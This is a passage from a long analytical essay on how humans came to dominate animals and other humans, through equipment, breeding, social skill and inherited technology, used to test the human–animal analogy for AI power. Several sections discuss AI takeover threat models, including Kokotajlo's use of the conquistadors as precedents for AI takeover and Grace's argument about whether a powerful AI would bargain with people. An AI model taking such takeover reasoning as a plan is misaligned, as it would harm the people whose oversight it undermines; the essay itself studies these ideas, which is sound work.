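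If a horse has accepted the trainer as its leader, it should follow the trainer outside the round pen. But horses that had learned to follow in a round pen did not do so in a pasture. Other researchers put unfamiliar mares and young horses together in a round pen to see whether mares treat young horses the way trainers do. The mares hardly ever chased the young horses, which often kept away from them.

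The theory also assumes that high-ranking horses lead. But rank mainly determines which horses get food or other scarce resources first, and any horse in a group may set off and the others may follow. Two studies found that horses followed high-ranking companions more often, but a third did not. In Hartmann's own tests, reported in The Horse, high-ranking horses rarely led in unfamiliar situations. In a 2017 position statement, the International Society for Equitation Science (ISES) advises against basing training on rank or leadership.

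Horses may still see people as social partners of some kind. They recognise individual handlers and remember how those people treated them. Hartmann and colleagues found no evidence that horses give people a rank, but this doesn't rule it out. Still, relief learning explains how horses behave in the round pen without any such assumption, and it is hard to explain in any other way why they don't follow people in the pasture. When a rider falls off, the horse usually goes back to the other horses. Riders therefore often have to overcome a horse's attachment to its herd, and can't simply rely on it.

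This is a bigger problem for Diamond than for Galton. Galton's argument requires only that animals stay together, which sheep and horses certainly do. Diamond's requires that a person can take the top position in the group, which doesn't seem to be true of horses, one of his 14 species.

### Ropes, bits and fences

Almost every technique described so far also uses equipment. A bit presses on a horse's mouth when the rider pulls the reins, so a person with little strength can cause discomfort and then relieve it immediately. Greek farmers tied one leg of a cow that kicked during milking. Keepers at one camp in Karnataka chain an elephant's front and back legs on one side to slow it down when they let it out to feed.

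Castration is a physical way of changing social behaviour. Removing the testicles, the main source of testosterone, makes male cattle and horses less aggressive and less interested in mates. Farmers can then plough with animals nearly as strong as bulls and keep males together without constant fighting. Castration also lets owners choose which males breed.

Fences mostly save labour. Without a fence, somebody has to watch the herd day and night, and American ranchers needed far fewer people to do this after barbed wire became cheap in the 1870s. Stockyards restrict movement more tightly with narrow passages called *races* and with *squeeze chutes*, which hold one animal still for a vet. Grandin's advice on movement is designed partly for such places, where the handler uses the cow's fear to get it into the chute and the steel chute then restrains it.

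The largest operations combined all these methods. *Kabini's History of Khedda Elephant Capture*, published by Nature inFocus, describes elephant drives in Mysore that used as many as a thousand men and forty tame elephants to move wild herds over long distances into a five-acre stockade. The drives were possible because wild elephants tend to stay together, but exploiting that tendency took a large workforce.

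### Breeding tamer animals

Selective breeding lets people change an animal's instincts as well as use them. Galton saw this happen among herders in southern Africa, apparently without anyone planning it. The wildest cattle ran away for good. The herders killed the most troublesome of the rest when they needed meat, and the tame ones that led the herd home lived longest and had the most calves.

*Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses* (2025) looked for signs of selective breeding in ancient and modern horse genomes at 266 places associated with known traits. If a variant becomes common much faster than chance would allow, breeders probably favoured horses that had it. This happened about 5,000 years ago near the gene ZFPM1, which affects anxiety in mice, according to Science News Explores' *Horses became gentle and easy to ride thanks to two gene mutations*. Intense selection near another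 gene, GSDMC, began about 4,750 years ago. Variants near that gene are linked to back pain in people, and in mice they affect the spine, strength and coordination. The researchers conclude that breeders first made horses calmer and then better at carrying riders.

The order fits the idea that people have to be able to handle an animal before they can put it to work. But the two dates are only about 250 years apart, and the evidence that ZFPM1 calms horses comes mainly from mice. In Nautilus' *What Made Horses Rideable*, the archaeologist William Taylor says that early horse transport relied heavily on chariots, and a strong back might also have helped horses pull them. But the oldest known chariots are about 4,000 years old, too recent to explain how the selection began. Ludovic Orlando, who led the research, says in Horse Journals' *Genetic Mutations Made Horses Gentle* that training methods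 also mattered but left no genetic trace.

An experiment with foxes gives more direct evidence that selection can produce tameness. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding from the fur-farm foxes that reacted most calmly to people. Within about six generations, some cubs wagged their tails and whined for human attention. Belyaev's first foxes were not truly wild, since their ancestors had spent decades on farms. But foxes do not live in herds, and the breeders made them friendly by using cages and careful records rather than skill at leading them.

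Dogs have probably changed the most. Galton remarked that a person can frighten a dog with an angry look or calm it with a kind one, but has less influence over an ox and none over a mosquito. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees or human-reared wolves at finding hidden food from cues such as pointing. Critics suspected that the dogs simply had more practice with people. In 2008 Monique Udell and colleagues found that well-socialised wolves could follow pointing better than pet dogs when both were tested outdoors, and that shelter dogs did badly.

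Puppies are a better test because they have had less time to learn. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared dog puppies with wolf puppies that had had more contact with people, sleeping beside them and eating from their hands. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 reliably used a human gesture to find food, while none of the 26 wolf puppies did. The same year, Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old retrievers and attributed over 40 percent of the variation in following a pointing finger to genes. Experience matters too, as Udell's shelter dogs suggest, but dogs seem to be born more ready than wolves to take direction from people. Hartmann and colleagues found no sign of a comparable inborn talent in horses, which seem to learn human gestures much as they learn anything else.

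### Sheep, horses and caged hens

Of these three animals, sheep are the ones people control most through social behaviour. On some British hills, flocks stay on their own unfenced patch because each lamb learns it from its mother, and a shepherd with a dog can gather them from miles of open ground. People still pen these sheep for shearing and slaughter. An experiment with electronic collars gives a rough idea of how far social behaviour can replace equipment. The collars sounded a warning when a sheep neared an invisible boundary, then shocked it if it kept going. *Social influence on the effectiveness of virtual fencing in sheep* compared groups of nine with active collars on all, six, three or none of the sheep. Over a short trial, six collars held the group as well as nine did, but three were not enough.

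With horses, people rely more on equipment, training and breeding. Living in groups makes horses easier to handle, and a nervous young horse may gain confidence from an older one. But a rider controls a horse mainly through pressure on its mouth and sides, which it has learned to relieve by turning or stopping. This control isn't purely physical, because it depends on learning, but animals with no social life at all can learn in the same way.

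People control caged hens almost entirely through equipment and breeding. A hen in a conventional cage has less floor space than a sheet of office paper. Electric light keeps her laying through the winter, a sloping floor rolls the eggs away, and breeders have raised her output to around 300 eggs a year, from perhaps a dozen in her wild ancestors. Chickens also have the best-known rank order of any animal, and the term "pecking order" comes from Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's first description of it in domestic fowl. Egg producers don't use this order to control hens, and one worker can look after tens of thousands of birds without knowing how they rank. Many producers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage from pecking.

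## Social skill aimed at the dominated compared with cooperation among the dominant

People can control animals, such as caged hens and ridden horses, without being part of the animals' social life. When anthropologists credit human success to social ability, they nearly always mean that people cooperate and learn from one another. Steering animals is a separate skill, which a person could lack while being very good at cooperating with and learning from other people. The evidence that this skill helped people dominate other species is much weaker than the evidence for cooperation and social learning.

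### Chimpanzee politics

Chimpanzees are a good test because their social life is complicated enough for skill to matter. In *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (1986), the primatologist Frans de Waal describes six years in which three adult males competed for the top rank at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. The oldest, Yeroen, held it until 1976. Luit then challenged him, and a younger male, Nikkie, took Luit's side against the females that came to Yeroen's defence. About a year after Luit's victory, Yeroen and Nikkie together made Nikkie the top male, although by then almost all the females supported Luit.

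Yeroen benefited from his alliance with Nikkie. In Nikkie's first year at the top, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either Nikkie or Luit. De Waal explains the alliance with a paradox from international politics, that strength can be a weakness. Luit was strong enough to keep most of the benefits of rank for himself, so he made a poor ally. Nikkie could not stay on top without Yeroen, which gave Yeroen much more influence. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, de Waal writes that the male with the most supporters usually wins, so size and strength are poor predictors of rank.

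The alliance broke down in July 1980. Yeroen screamed for help keeping Luit away from a female, and Nikkie walked off. Two days later Yeroen and Nikkie both came out of their night cage badly bitten, and Luit was the top male, apparently without having fought for it. Ten weeks later, the other two seem to have attacked him together at night. Luit lost several toes and both testicles, and died the next evening despite more than three hours of surgery.

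Nobody saw either fight, so de Waal inferred what happened from the injuries and years of records. The records are fairly good evidence that the alliances were real. Luit and Nikkie usually accounted for 14 percent of the three males' joint displays, but this rose to 30 percent when a female was in heat, which was when Yeroen had most to lose. De Waal's suggestion that Yeroen was enforcing a deal is more speculative. Wild males also form coalitions, and *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* reports that pairs who spent more time together were more likely to attack others jointly.

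To gain power over these chimpanzees by their own methods, a person would have had to become a useful ally. That would have meant grooming the right partners, taking sides in fights between animals much stronger than a human, and noticing when a partner was starting to side with a rival. Even experienced chimpanzees got this wrong. In *At least Nixon kept his nuts* (1998), de Waal recalls that Yeroen later teamed up with a fourth male, Dandy, against Nikkie, who drowned in 1984 trying to jump the zoo's moat.

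The zoo's staff had no such position and did not need one, because they had the moat, the night cages and the food. Their skill at chimpanzee politics was limited. After the first fight, the keeper spent weeks trying to separate the three males every evening, but they resisted so strongly that the staff gave up and let them sleep together if they insisted. De Waal believed at the time that chimpanzees could judge their own relationships better than human observers could. Luit died under that policy, and although one of the best-informed observers of chimpanzee politics had misjudged it at a crucial moment, the zoo's control over the colony was never in doubt.

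People needed even less of this skill to dominate wild chimpanzees. IUCN (2016), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, attributes their decline to poaching, infectious disease and habitat loss from human activities. According to *Human-Borne Pathogens*, they have already disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo. A logger who clears a forest may never see a chimpanzee, and a visitor with a cold can unintentionally infect a whole group.

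### What people needed to control different animals

The table gives rough judgments about what people needed in order to gain the control they have over four kinds of animal.

| | Understand the animal's behaviour? | Influence it through its instincts? | Cooperate with one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct large animals | Yes, to find and approach them | Seldom | Yes, often in small parties |
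| Wild apes | Hunters did; loggers and farmers did not | No | Yes, mostly through trade and industry |
| Herd livestock | Yes | Yes in open country, much less behind fences | Somewhat; one herder can manage a flock |
| Dogs | Yes | Yes | Hardly; one owner is enough |

People influenced livestock and dogs through the animals' instincts because they wanted them alive and doing something useful. They mostly killed or displaced other species, which did not require influencing what those animals wanted. Social control of animals therefore seems to be more a way of using them than of gaining power over them.

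The column on cooperation is less informative than it looks, because people do almost everything with some help from others and a clear "no" would be hard to find. Communal bison drives are better evidence that cooperation mattered.

Hunters need to understand an antelope well enough to predict what it will do, but this isn't a social skill, because they don't need to persuade it of anything. Understanding an animal is easy to confuse with social skill because both involve another creature's mind. Louis Liebenberg, who learned from trackers in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that trackers reason much as scientists do. When the tracks disappear on hard ground, a tracker guesses where the animal was heading, perhaps towards shade or water, and looks for fresh tracks there. Ideally, the antelope never notices that it is being followed. A sailor uses a similar ability to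 predict a storm.

Hunters sometimes influence their prey as well. A hunter who imitates the call of a female moose in the mating season can get a bull to approach. These tricks save a lot of walking, but hunters without them can still follow the moose.

### Birds that lead people to honey

People also influence some wild animals without controlling them. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, eats beeswax but needs help getting it out of nests guarded by bees. People can drive off the bees with smoke and open a nest with an axe, but they have trouble finding nests. So the bird approaches people with a chattering call, flies ahead of them towards a nest and eats the wax they leave behind. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* notes that the greater honeyguide is the only one of Africa's 17 honeyguide species confirmed to cooperate with people.

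Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg compared this call with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the hunters' chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 percent, and their overall chance of being led to a bees' nest from 17 to 54 percent. The chance of finding a nest rose by a larger factor than the chance of being guided, so the call probably also helped to keep birds guiding once they had started.

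Honeyguides respond best to the call that local people use. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* describes a 2023 experiment in which honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate with someone giving the local Hadza whistle as with someone giving the Yao call. In Mozambique, the local Yao call worked almost twice as well as the Hadza whistle.

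Honey-hunters' calls to honeyguides differ even within one part of Mozambique. Recordings of 131 hunters in 13 villages showed that the calls differed more the further apart the villages were (University of Cape Town, *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides*, 2026). Differences in habitat did not explain this, and hunters who had moved seemed to use the calls of their new village. People apparently learn how to influence honeyguides from their neighbours, as they learn most other know-how.

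The exchange between honeyguides and people isn't always fair. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* (2014) estimates that honeyguides increased the rate at which the Hadza found bees' nests by 560 percent and helped them get 8 to 10 percent of their diet. But the Hadza hid, buried or burned leftover honeycomb to keep the bird hungry so that it would guide them again.

The Yao leave wax for honeyguides, partly because they believe that an unrewarded bird will find them fewer nests and may lead them to a dangerous animal. Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, report that honeyguides led people to something other than bees on 4 of 108 hunts in 2018, three times to a snake and once to a dead mammal. This was no more common after people had not rewarded a bird, although the comparison covered only 11 hunts. The researchers think the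 birds probably misremembered where a nest was. The belief in punishment may still benefit honeyguides, because it gives people a reason to reward them.

Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, found that following honeyguides in Eswatini is mainly a pastime of boys who herd cattle. These boys can drive their cattle home whether or not the animals want to go, but they can only call a honeyguide and hope that it comes.

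### How dogs and cats influence people

Pets can't force anyone to feed them, but they can appeal to instincts that people evolved for raising children, much as a young cuckoo exploits a reed warbler's parental instincts. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues recorded ten cats and found that their purrs when seeking food contained a higher-pitched element, similar in frequency to a baby's cry. Listeners rated these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they had never owned a cat.

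Dogs can raise their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look bigger and more childlike. In 2013 Bridget Waller and colleagues observed 27 shelter dogs and found that dogs that did this more often were adopted sooner. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues dissected dogs and wolves, and reported that the muscle responsible was well developed in dogs but not in wolves. They suggested that people had unknowingly favoured dogs that could make the expression. But in 2024 Heather Smith and colleagues found the muscle in African wild dogs too, so it can evolve without selection by people.

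Such appeals probably help explain why people feed so many dogs and cats, but they don't give pets control over people. Owners decide whether their animals can breed, and American shelters kill hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs a year. The weaker party can gain a lot by social means, but a pet keeps those gains only while someone cares about it.

### When people conquered people

Social skill aimed at the dominated mattered much more in some conquests of one human group by another. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, asks how a few Europeans defeated much larger powers in the early sixteenth century.

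Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When the city rose against the Spaniards, they fled with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army at most.

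Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. The Spaniards later governed through puppet rulers. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and relied on local allies to seize ports from richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo considers Afonso's plan complete by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year.

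Kokotajlo accepts that technology was important but doubts that it was enough. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans were also better at diplomacy and strategy. They could tell when to break a promise and whom to recruit, perhaps because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. The Incas had never met anyone like Pizarro, who could copy what Cortés had done.

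Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. The objection is strong for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro arrived. It is weaker for Mexico, where smallpox broke out only after Cortés had captured the emperor and, as Kokotajlo points out, killed Cortés's allies too. It doesn't apply to Afonso. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

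The local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that the Europeans were unusually cunning. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives much of the credit for the fall of the Aztecs to the peoples who fought beside Cortés. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Aztecs for generations and had good reason to use the Spaniards. Cortés also depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At first, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya had to translate her words from Maya into Spanish. It's hard to say how much of the diplomacy was hers rather than Cortés's.

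Small expeditions also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The expedition may have failed partly because Florida had no emperor to seize and no empire with resentful subjects to recruit.

Whether Cortés manipulated the Tlaxcalans or they manipulated him, he could not have taken Tenochtitlan without help from people in the region he was conquering. Hunters could not recruit mammoths to help them against other mammoths. The nearest equivalent is the use of tame elephants to help control newly captured ones, but people first had to capture and train the tame elephants.

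### Threats and bargains

People are easier to recruit than animals because they understand promises and bribes. The same abilities also help them recognise a threat before it reaches them, warn their neighbours and agree on a plan to resist. Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he could not retake the capital. Chimpanzees can gang up on a rival in their own community, but they can't organise against a logging company or offer it anything in return for leaving.

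Grace (2023) responds to the argument that a powerful AI would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning inside pipes. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People could not force ants to do this work, and they don't pay for it because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. People can't even offer ants a deal to leave them alone if they move out of the kitchen. An AI could talk to people, so people would not be in the ants' position, at least as long as they had something to offer.

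Two parties that can communicate may still be unable to bargain about the most important things. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and learn to tell them where food and predators are, but can't explain an infectious disease to them. People might similarly be able to bargain with a far more intelligent machine about simple things but fail to understand the most important ones. Grace would reply that useful bargains can be simple, since a warning to move out of the way would save many ants.

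A bargain is also worth little if the stronger side can break it safely. The Spaniards violated treaties with the peoples who had helped them and took control of the whole region. But Tlaxcala's leaders could at least send delegations to the king of Spain to complain, and they won privileges that other towns didn't have, including exemptions from some kinds of tribute.

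## Whether socially transmitted technology counts as a technological or a social route

Cortés took Tenochtitlan with steel and with allies, which look like a technological and a social route to power. The steel also depended on social learning, because nobody in his army had invented it. Spanish smiths had learned steelmaking from older smiths, much as hunters learned to make spears and bows, and Amazonian cooks learned to make poisonous roots safe. If people owe every tool to other people, every technological advantage began as a social one, and it may make no sense to ask which gave humans power over other species.

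A good deal of evidence supports this argument. *The cultural evolution of technology* says that technology, with examples including spears, bows and stone tools, was crucial to the spread of people into almost every habitat on land by about 10,000 years ago. Few if any hunters could have invented a good bow alone. Even the reasoning that goes into a new tool is partly inherited from earlier generations. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that many societies had no exact numbers above three, so an engineer who calculates the load on a beam is using arithmetic that took people thousands of years to develop.

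The argument would be weaker if toolmakers usually understood why their tools work. Someone who fully understood bows could improve them alone, and perhaps reinvent them if everyone else forgot how to make them. But if bow makers mostly follow a recipe they can't explain, the know-how depends much more on the group that hands it down.

### A wheel on a slope

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

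Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning, and weights that put it off balance in the right direction give it a better start. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their last try, the first students' wheels took about 29 seconds on average and the fifth students' took under 25 (the best possible time was about 23). But students' scores on the prediction test stayed at around four and a half out of ten. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories left out at least one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other.

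Derex and his colleagues concluded that people can improve a technology without understanding it any better, but they did not show that people can do so with no understanding at all. The students knew something from the start, because their initial test scores were above the 3.3 or so expected from random guessing. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin notes that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects.

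François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed because it let students answer "no difference", which was never correct. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, whatever they knew. The Lyon group built their own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that understanding then rose along with the wheel's speed. The group concludes that *technical reasoning*, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects, is important for improving technology, and that social learning gives people material to reason about.

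The result does not fully support that conclusion. A student who inherits a fast wheel also has a better wheel to learn from, so greater understanding could be an effect of the improvement rather than its cause.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the prediction test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The fifth generation's theories were worse, perhaps because the writers knew that nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. This makes the flat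 scores in the original experiment much weaker evidence that understanding did not improve.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested what reasoning contributes by giving some participants nothing to reason about. They divided 900 people, again in chains of five, into three groups. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another moved four sliders that earned the same payoffs as the wheel's weights, without knowing that a wheel was involved. For the third, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the 20,736 possible settings, so that a good setting gave no clue to where a better one might be.

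Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups. Even with shuffled payoffs, people sometimes found a good setting by luck, and the next person could keep it. But people did better when the payoffs had a pattern. In the first of two experiments, some of this lead came from a habit of setting all the weights at equal distances, which happened to work well, so Saral and colleagues changed the task to make the habit no longer help. People who had a pattern to reason about then led by about 4 pence per try, roughly what people with shuffled payoffs gained through luck and copying over four generations, at about 1 penny per generation.

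Most of that lead came in the first three generations. After that, the best settings were close to ones where the wheel would not roll, and a rough idea of how it worked no longer helped much. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no difference to the payoffs in either experiment.

Reasoning speeds up improvement, at least early on, but some improvement can happen without it. It is less clear whether people can invent a new kind of tool without reasoning. The participants only had to find better settings for something that already existed, and Saral and colleagues accept that creating new technologies may require reasoning that their task did not.

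### Bows and cassava

Real toolmakers have had much longer to learn than students with five tries. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood of 64 Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, aged 15 to 77. The researchers asked the makers how a small change to a bow, such as a stronger pull or a wider gap between the string and the bow, would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot.

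The bow makers understood some of these effects and not others. Hadza boys start making bows at about three, but older men did no better than younger ones, and nobody seemed to know much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Henrich told Patel that the men could not say much about how other kinds of wood would behave because they had never tried any. He also suggested that experience might teach them so little because almost any change to a good design makes it worse, so they have little reason to experiment.

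These interviews are good evidence that people can make excellent bows without a full theory of them, but weaker evidence about how people developed the bow, since earlier makers still trying out designs may have understood more. A maker may also know things by feel that he can't put into words, and people can recognise an improvement without being able to explain it. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* found that hunters in several Namibian villages make very similar weapons, partly because they share and exchange them. Yet they readily switched from bone arrowheads to metal ones, and more recently began making quivers from plastic pipe.

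Cassava is a harder case because a cook who reasoned that thorough boiling makes food safe would be wrong about bitter cassava. The root stores a compound called linamarin apart from an enzyme that breaks it down and releases cyanide. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* explains that grating the root brings the two together, so the cyanide can escape as a gas. Boiling or frying fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because the heat disables the enzyme.

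Henrich uses cassava to argue that people often have to copy a procedure on trust. *Cassavas*, an online discussion of his book, quotes his estimate that Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of the day removing the poison from cassava. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler explanation, that people process cassava fully because it tastes better that way. Henrich told Patel that unprocessed bitter cassava tastes bad and that rinsing improves the taste, but he thinks a rinsed root can still poison people slowly.

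The harm from cassava can be fast or slow. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* describes a 2017 outbreak in Uganda in which people fell ill within hours of eating contaminated flour. A cook could easily learn from that. Smaller doses also do harm, but no parent could trace it to a particular meal. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports lower test performance among apparently healthy children in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where people eat a lot of bitter cassava.

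If every step improves the taste, Mercier and Morin can explain why people keep up the whole procedure without supposing that they copy blindly. The cooks would have a good reason to follow it, but that reason would not explain why it keeps their children healthy. Whether people copy blindly or cook for taste, the procedure has effects they don't understand.

That supports the first half of the collapse argument, that complicated technology is social in origin. But learning from others also takes reasoning, so its origin isn't purely social. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that people can't reproduce someone else's use of a tool without some grasp of cause and effect.

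### Origin, operation and target

Even if all technology were social in origin, using it need not be a social act. Someone who learned archery from an uncle could shoot deer while living alone on an island, and the arrows would do the same damage however the archer had learned to shoot.

The collapse argument conflates three questions: where the know-how came from, how the power operates, and whom it acts on. The third matters mainly because some kinds of power have to influence the target's mind and others don't. A rifle is social in origin, because it took generations of gunsmiths and chemists to develop, but it works physically, and the shooter doesn't need to influence the target's mind. A cuckoo chick, by contrast, gets its food by influencing the minds of its foster parents, but no other cuckoo taught it to beg.

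| | Where the know-how came from | What does the work | Must it influence the target's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a gorilla | Generations of gunsmiths and chemists | A bullet | No |
| Driving bison over a cliff | Older hunters | A crowd of people, then the fall | Yes, through fear and herding |
| Calling a honeyguide | Neighbours | A sound | Yes |
| A beaver damming a stream | Mostly instinct | Wood and mud | No |
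| A cuckoo chick begging | Mostly instinct | A sound | Yes |

The technological and social routes to power differ in how they operate, so shooting a gorilla still counts as technological even though other people designed the gun. The bison drive used the social route twice, because the hunters cooperated with one another and exploited the herd's fear.

The difference in operation affects who can resist. A honeyguide may not come when someone calls, a ewe may reject the orphan that a farmer offers her, and hunters can refuse to join a bison drive. A gorilla cannot refuse a bullet, and the only people whose refusal could save it are the hunter and those who supply the gun and ammunition. Calling all of these social power, because people learned all of them from others, would hide this difference.

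### Dividing the credit

It is still tempting to ask how much of human dominance was due to technology and how much to social life. A made-up example shows why this question has no single answer. Suppose that a group's power depends on its know-how, K, and on how many people it can organise, C:

> power = K × C

One group has a K of 100 and a C of 10, so its power is 1,000. Another has a K and a C of 1, so its power is 1. The table shows four ways to divide the credit for the difference in power.

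| Method | Credit to know-how | Credit to organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise K first, then C | 10% | 90% |
| Raise C first, then K | 99% | 1% |
| Compare on a log scale | 67% | 33% |
| Assume K grew as the square of C | 0% | 100% |

Whichever factor rises last gets most of the credit, because it multiplies the other's effect. If K rises first, power goes from 1 to 100, and C then adds 900. If C rises first, power goes from 1 to 10, and K then adds 990. A logarithmic scale removes this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so know-how gets two-thirds of the credit in either order.

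But suppose the stronger group knows more because it organised more people, and that K grew as the square of C. The numbers stay the same, because 10 squared is 100. Power now equals C² × C, or C³, so organisation explains the whole thousandfold difference.

Both answers are right, but to different questions. Know-how gets two-thirds of the credit if we ask what each factor contributes now. If the group lost its know-how but stayed organised, its power would fall from 1,000 to 10, whereas if it lost its organisation but kept its know-how, its power would fall only to 100. Organisation gets all the credit if we ask what would have happened had the group never organised more people. It would never have gained the know-how either, so its power would still be 1.

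The same numbers also fit the opposite history. If C grew as the square root of K, then know-how came first and made the organisation possible, so all the credit should go to know-how. Comparing the two groups can't show which history happened. Human history probably involved some of each. Know-how can depend on the number of learners, as in Henrich's model, but farming also fed far more people, which allowed them to cooperate in larger groups. The collapse argument counts only the effect of social life on technology, and someone who counted only the reverse effect could argue equally well that social power was technological all along.

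### Know-how without its makers

Technological and social routes are therefore different ways of exercising power, but humans' tools and social life were not independent sources of it. But the social origin of technology doesn't mean that only members of the society that made it can use it.

People have often acquired know-how from other societies. Amundsen learned in two years what the Netsilik had taken generations to develop. About 1,400 years ago, people across western North America replaced the spear-thrower with the bow, and *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* describes the change as fast. If so, most of them presumably learned about the bow from neighbours rather than inventing it. Henrich told Patel that groups sometimes copy a rival's better tools, perhaps after taking in a few migrants who know how to make them.

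Learning an invention is usually much easier than making it. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that people rarely thought of the wheel, the pulley or the screw, but anyone who sees a working one can grasp the idea and use it for something else. People can sometimes learn from a finished object without a teacher. In an experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people with no experience made and improved baskets, partly by reasoning about cause and effect. The researchers think early humans could have worked out how to make a simple tool by studying a discarded one, but they find this much less plausible when the object doesn't show how it was made. Cassava flour, for example, gives little clue that the root has to be grated before it is heated.

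Some skills are hard to pass on without a person to teach them. Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022), in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill among BaYaka*, found that teaching helps adolescents in the Congo Basin learn to hunt with spears. For modern industry, Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research suggesting that countries can't develop a new industry unless they already have related ones, because much of the necessary skill comes from hands-on training rather than manuals. An outsider with only written records would miss these skills, so how much know-how people have written down matters, including for AI systems trained on human text.

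An outsider may also need to know why a technique works. A recipe is enough while the materials and environment stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to understand a technique to adapt it to new ones. A capable reasoner could make up for some missing instruction by experimenting, but experiments take time, and some, like eating badly processed cassava, do harm that appears only years later.

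People can also use a tool without being able to replace it. The Ju/'hoan hunters who use metal arrowheads and plastic pipe can kill an antelope without knowing how to make metal or plastic. They don't have to belong to the societies that produce these materials, but they need someone to keep producing them. A lone rifleman can likewise use what an industry has made until the cartridges run out, but then needs a supplier or the ability to make more.

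## What critics and defenders of the human–animal analogy conclude about AI

People can use know-how that strangers developed, as long as they can learn it and get the materials it requires. Much of the dispute over the human–animal analogy is about whether machines could do the same. Critics mostly argue that intelligence alone did not give humans their power, so it would not give machines power either. Defenders answer that machines could acquire whatever else humans needed, perhaps much faster than people did.

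Many of these exchanges began as arguments about an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI system that is good at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines are far more capable than people.

### Brains and civilisation

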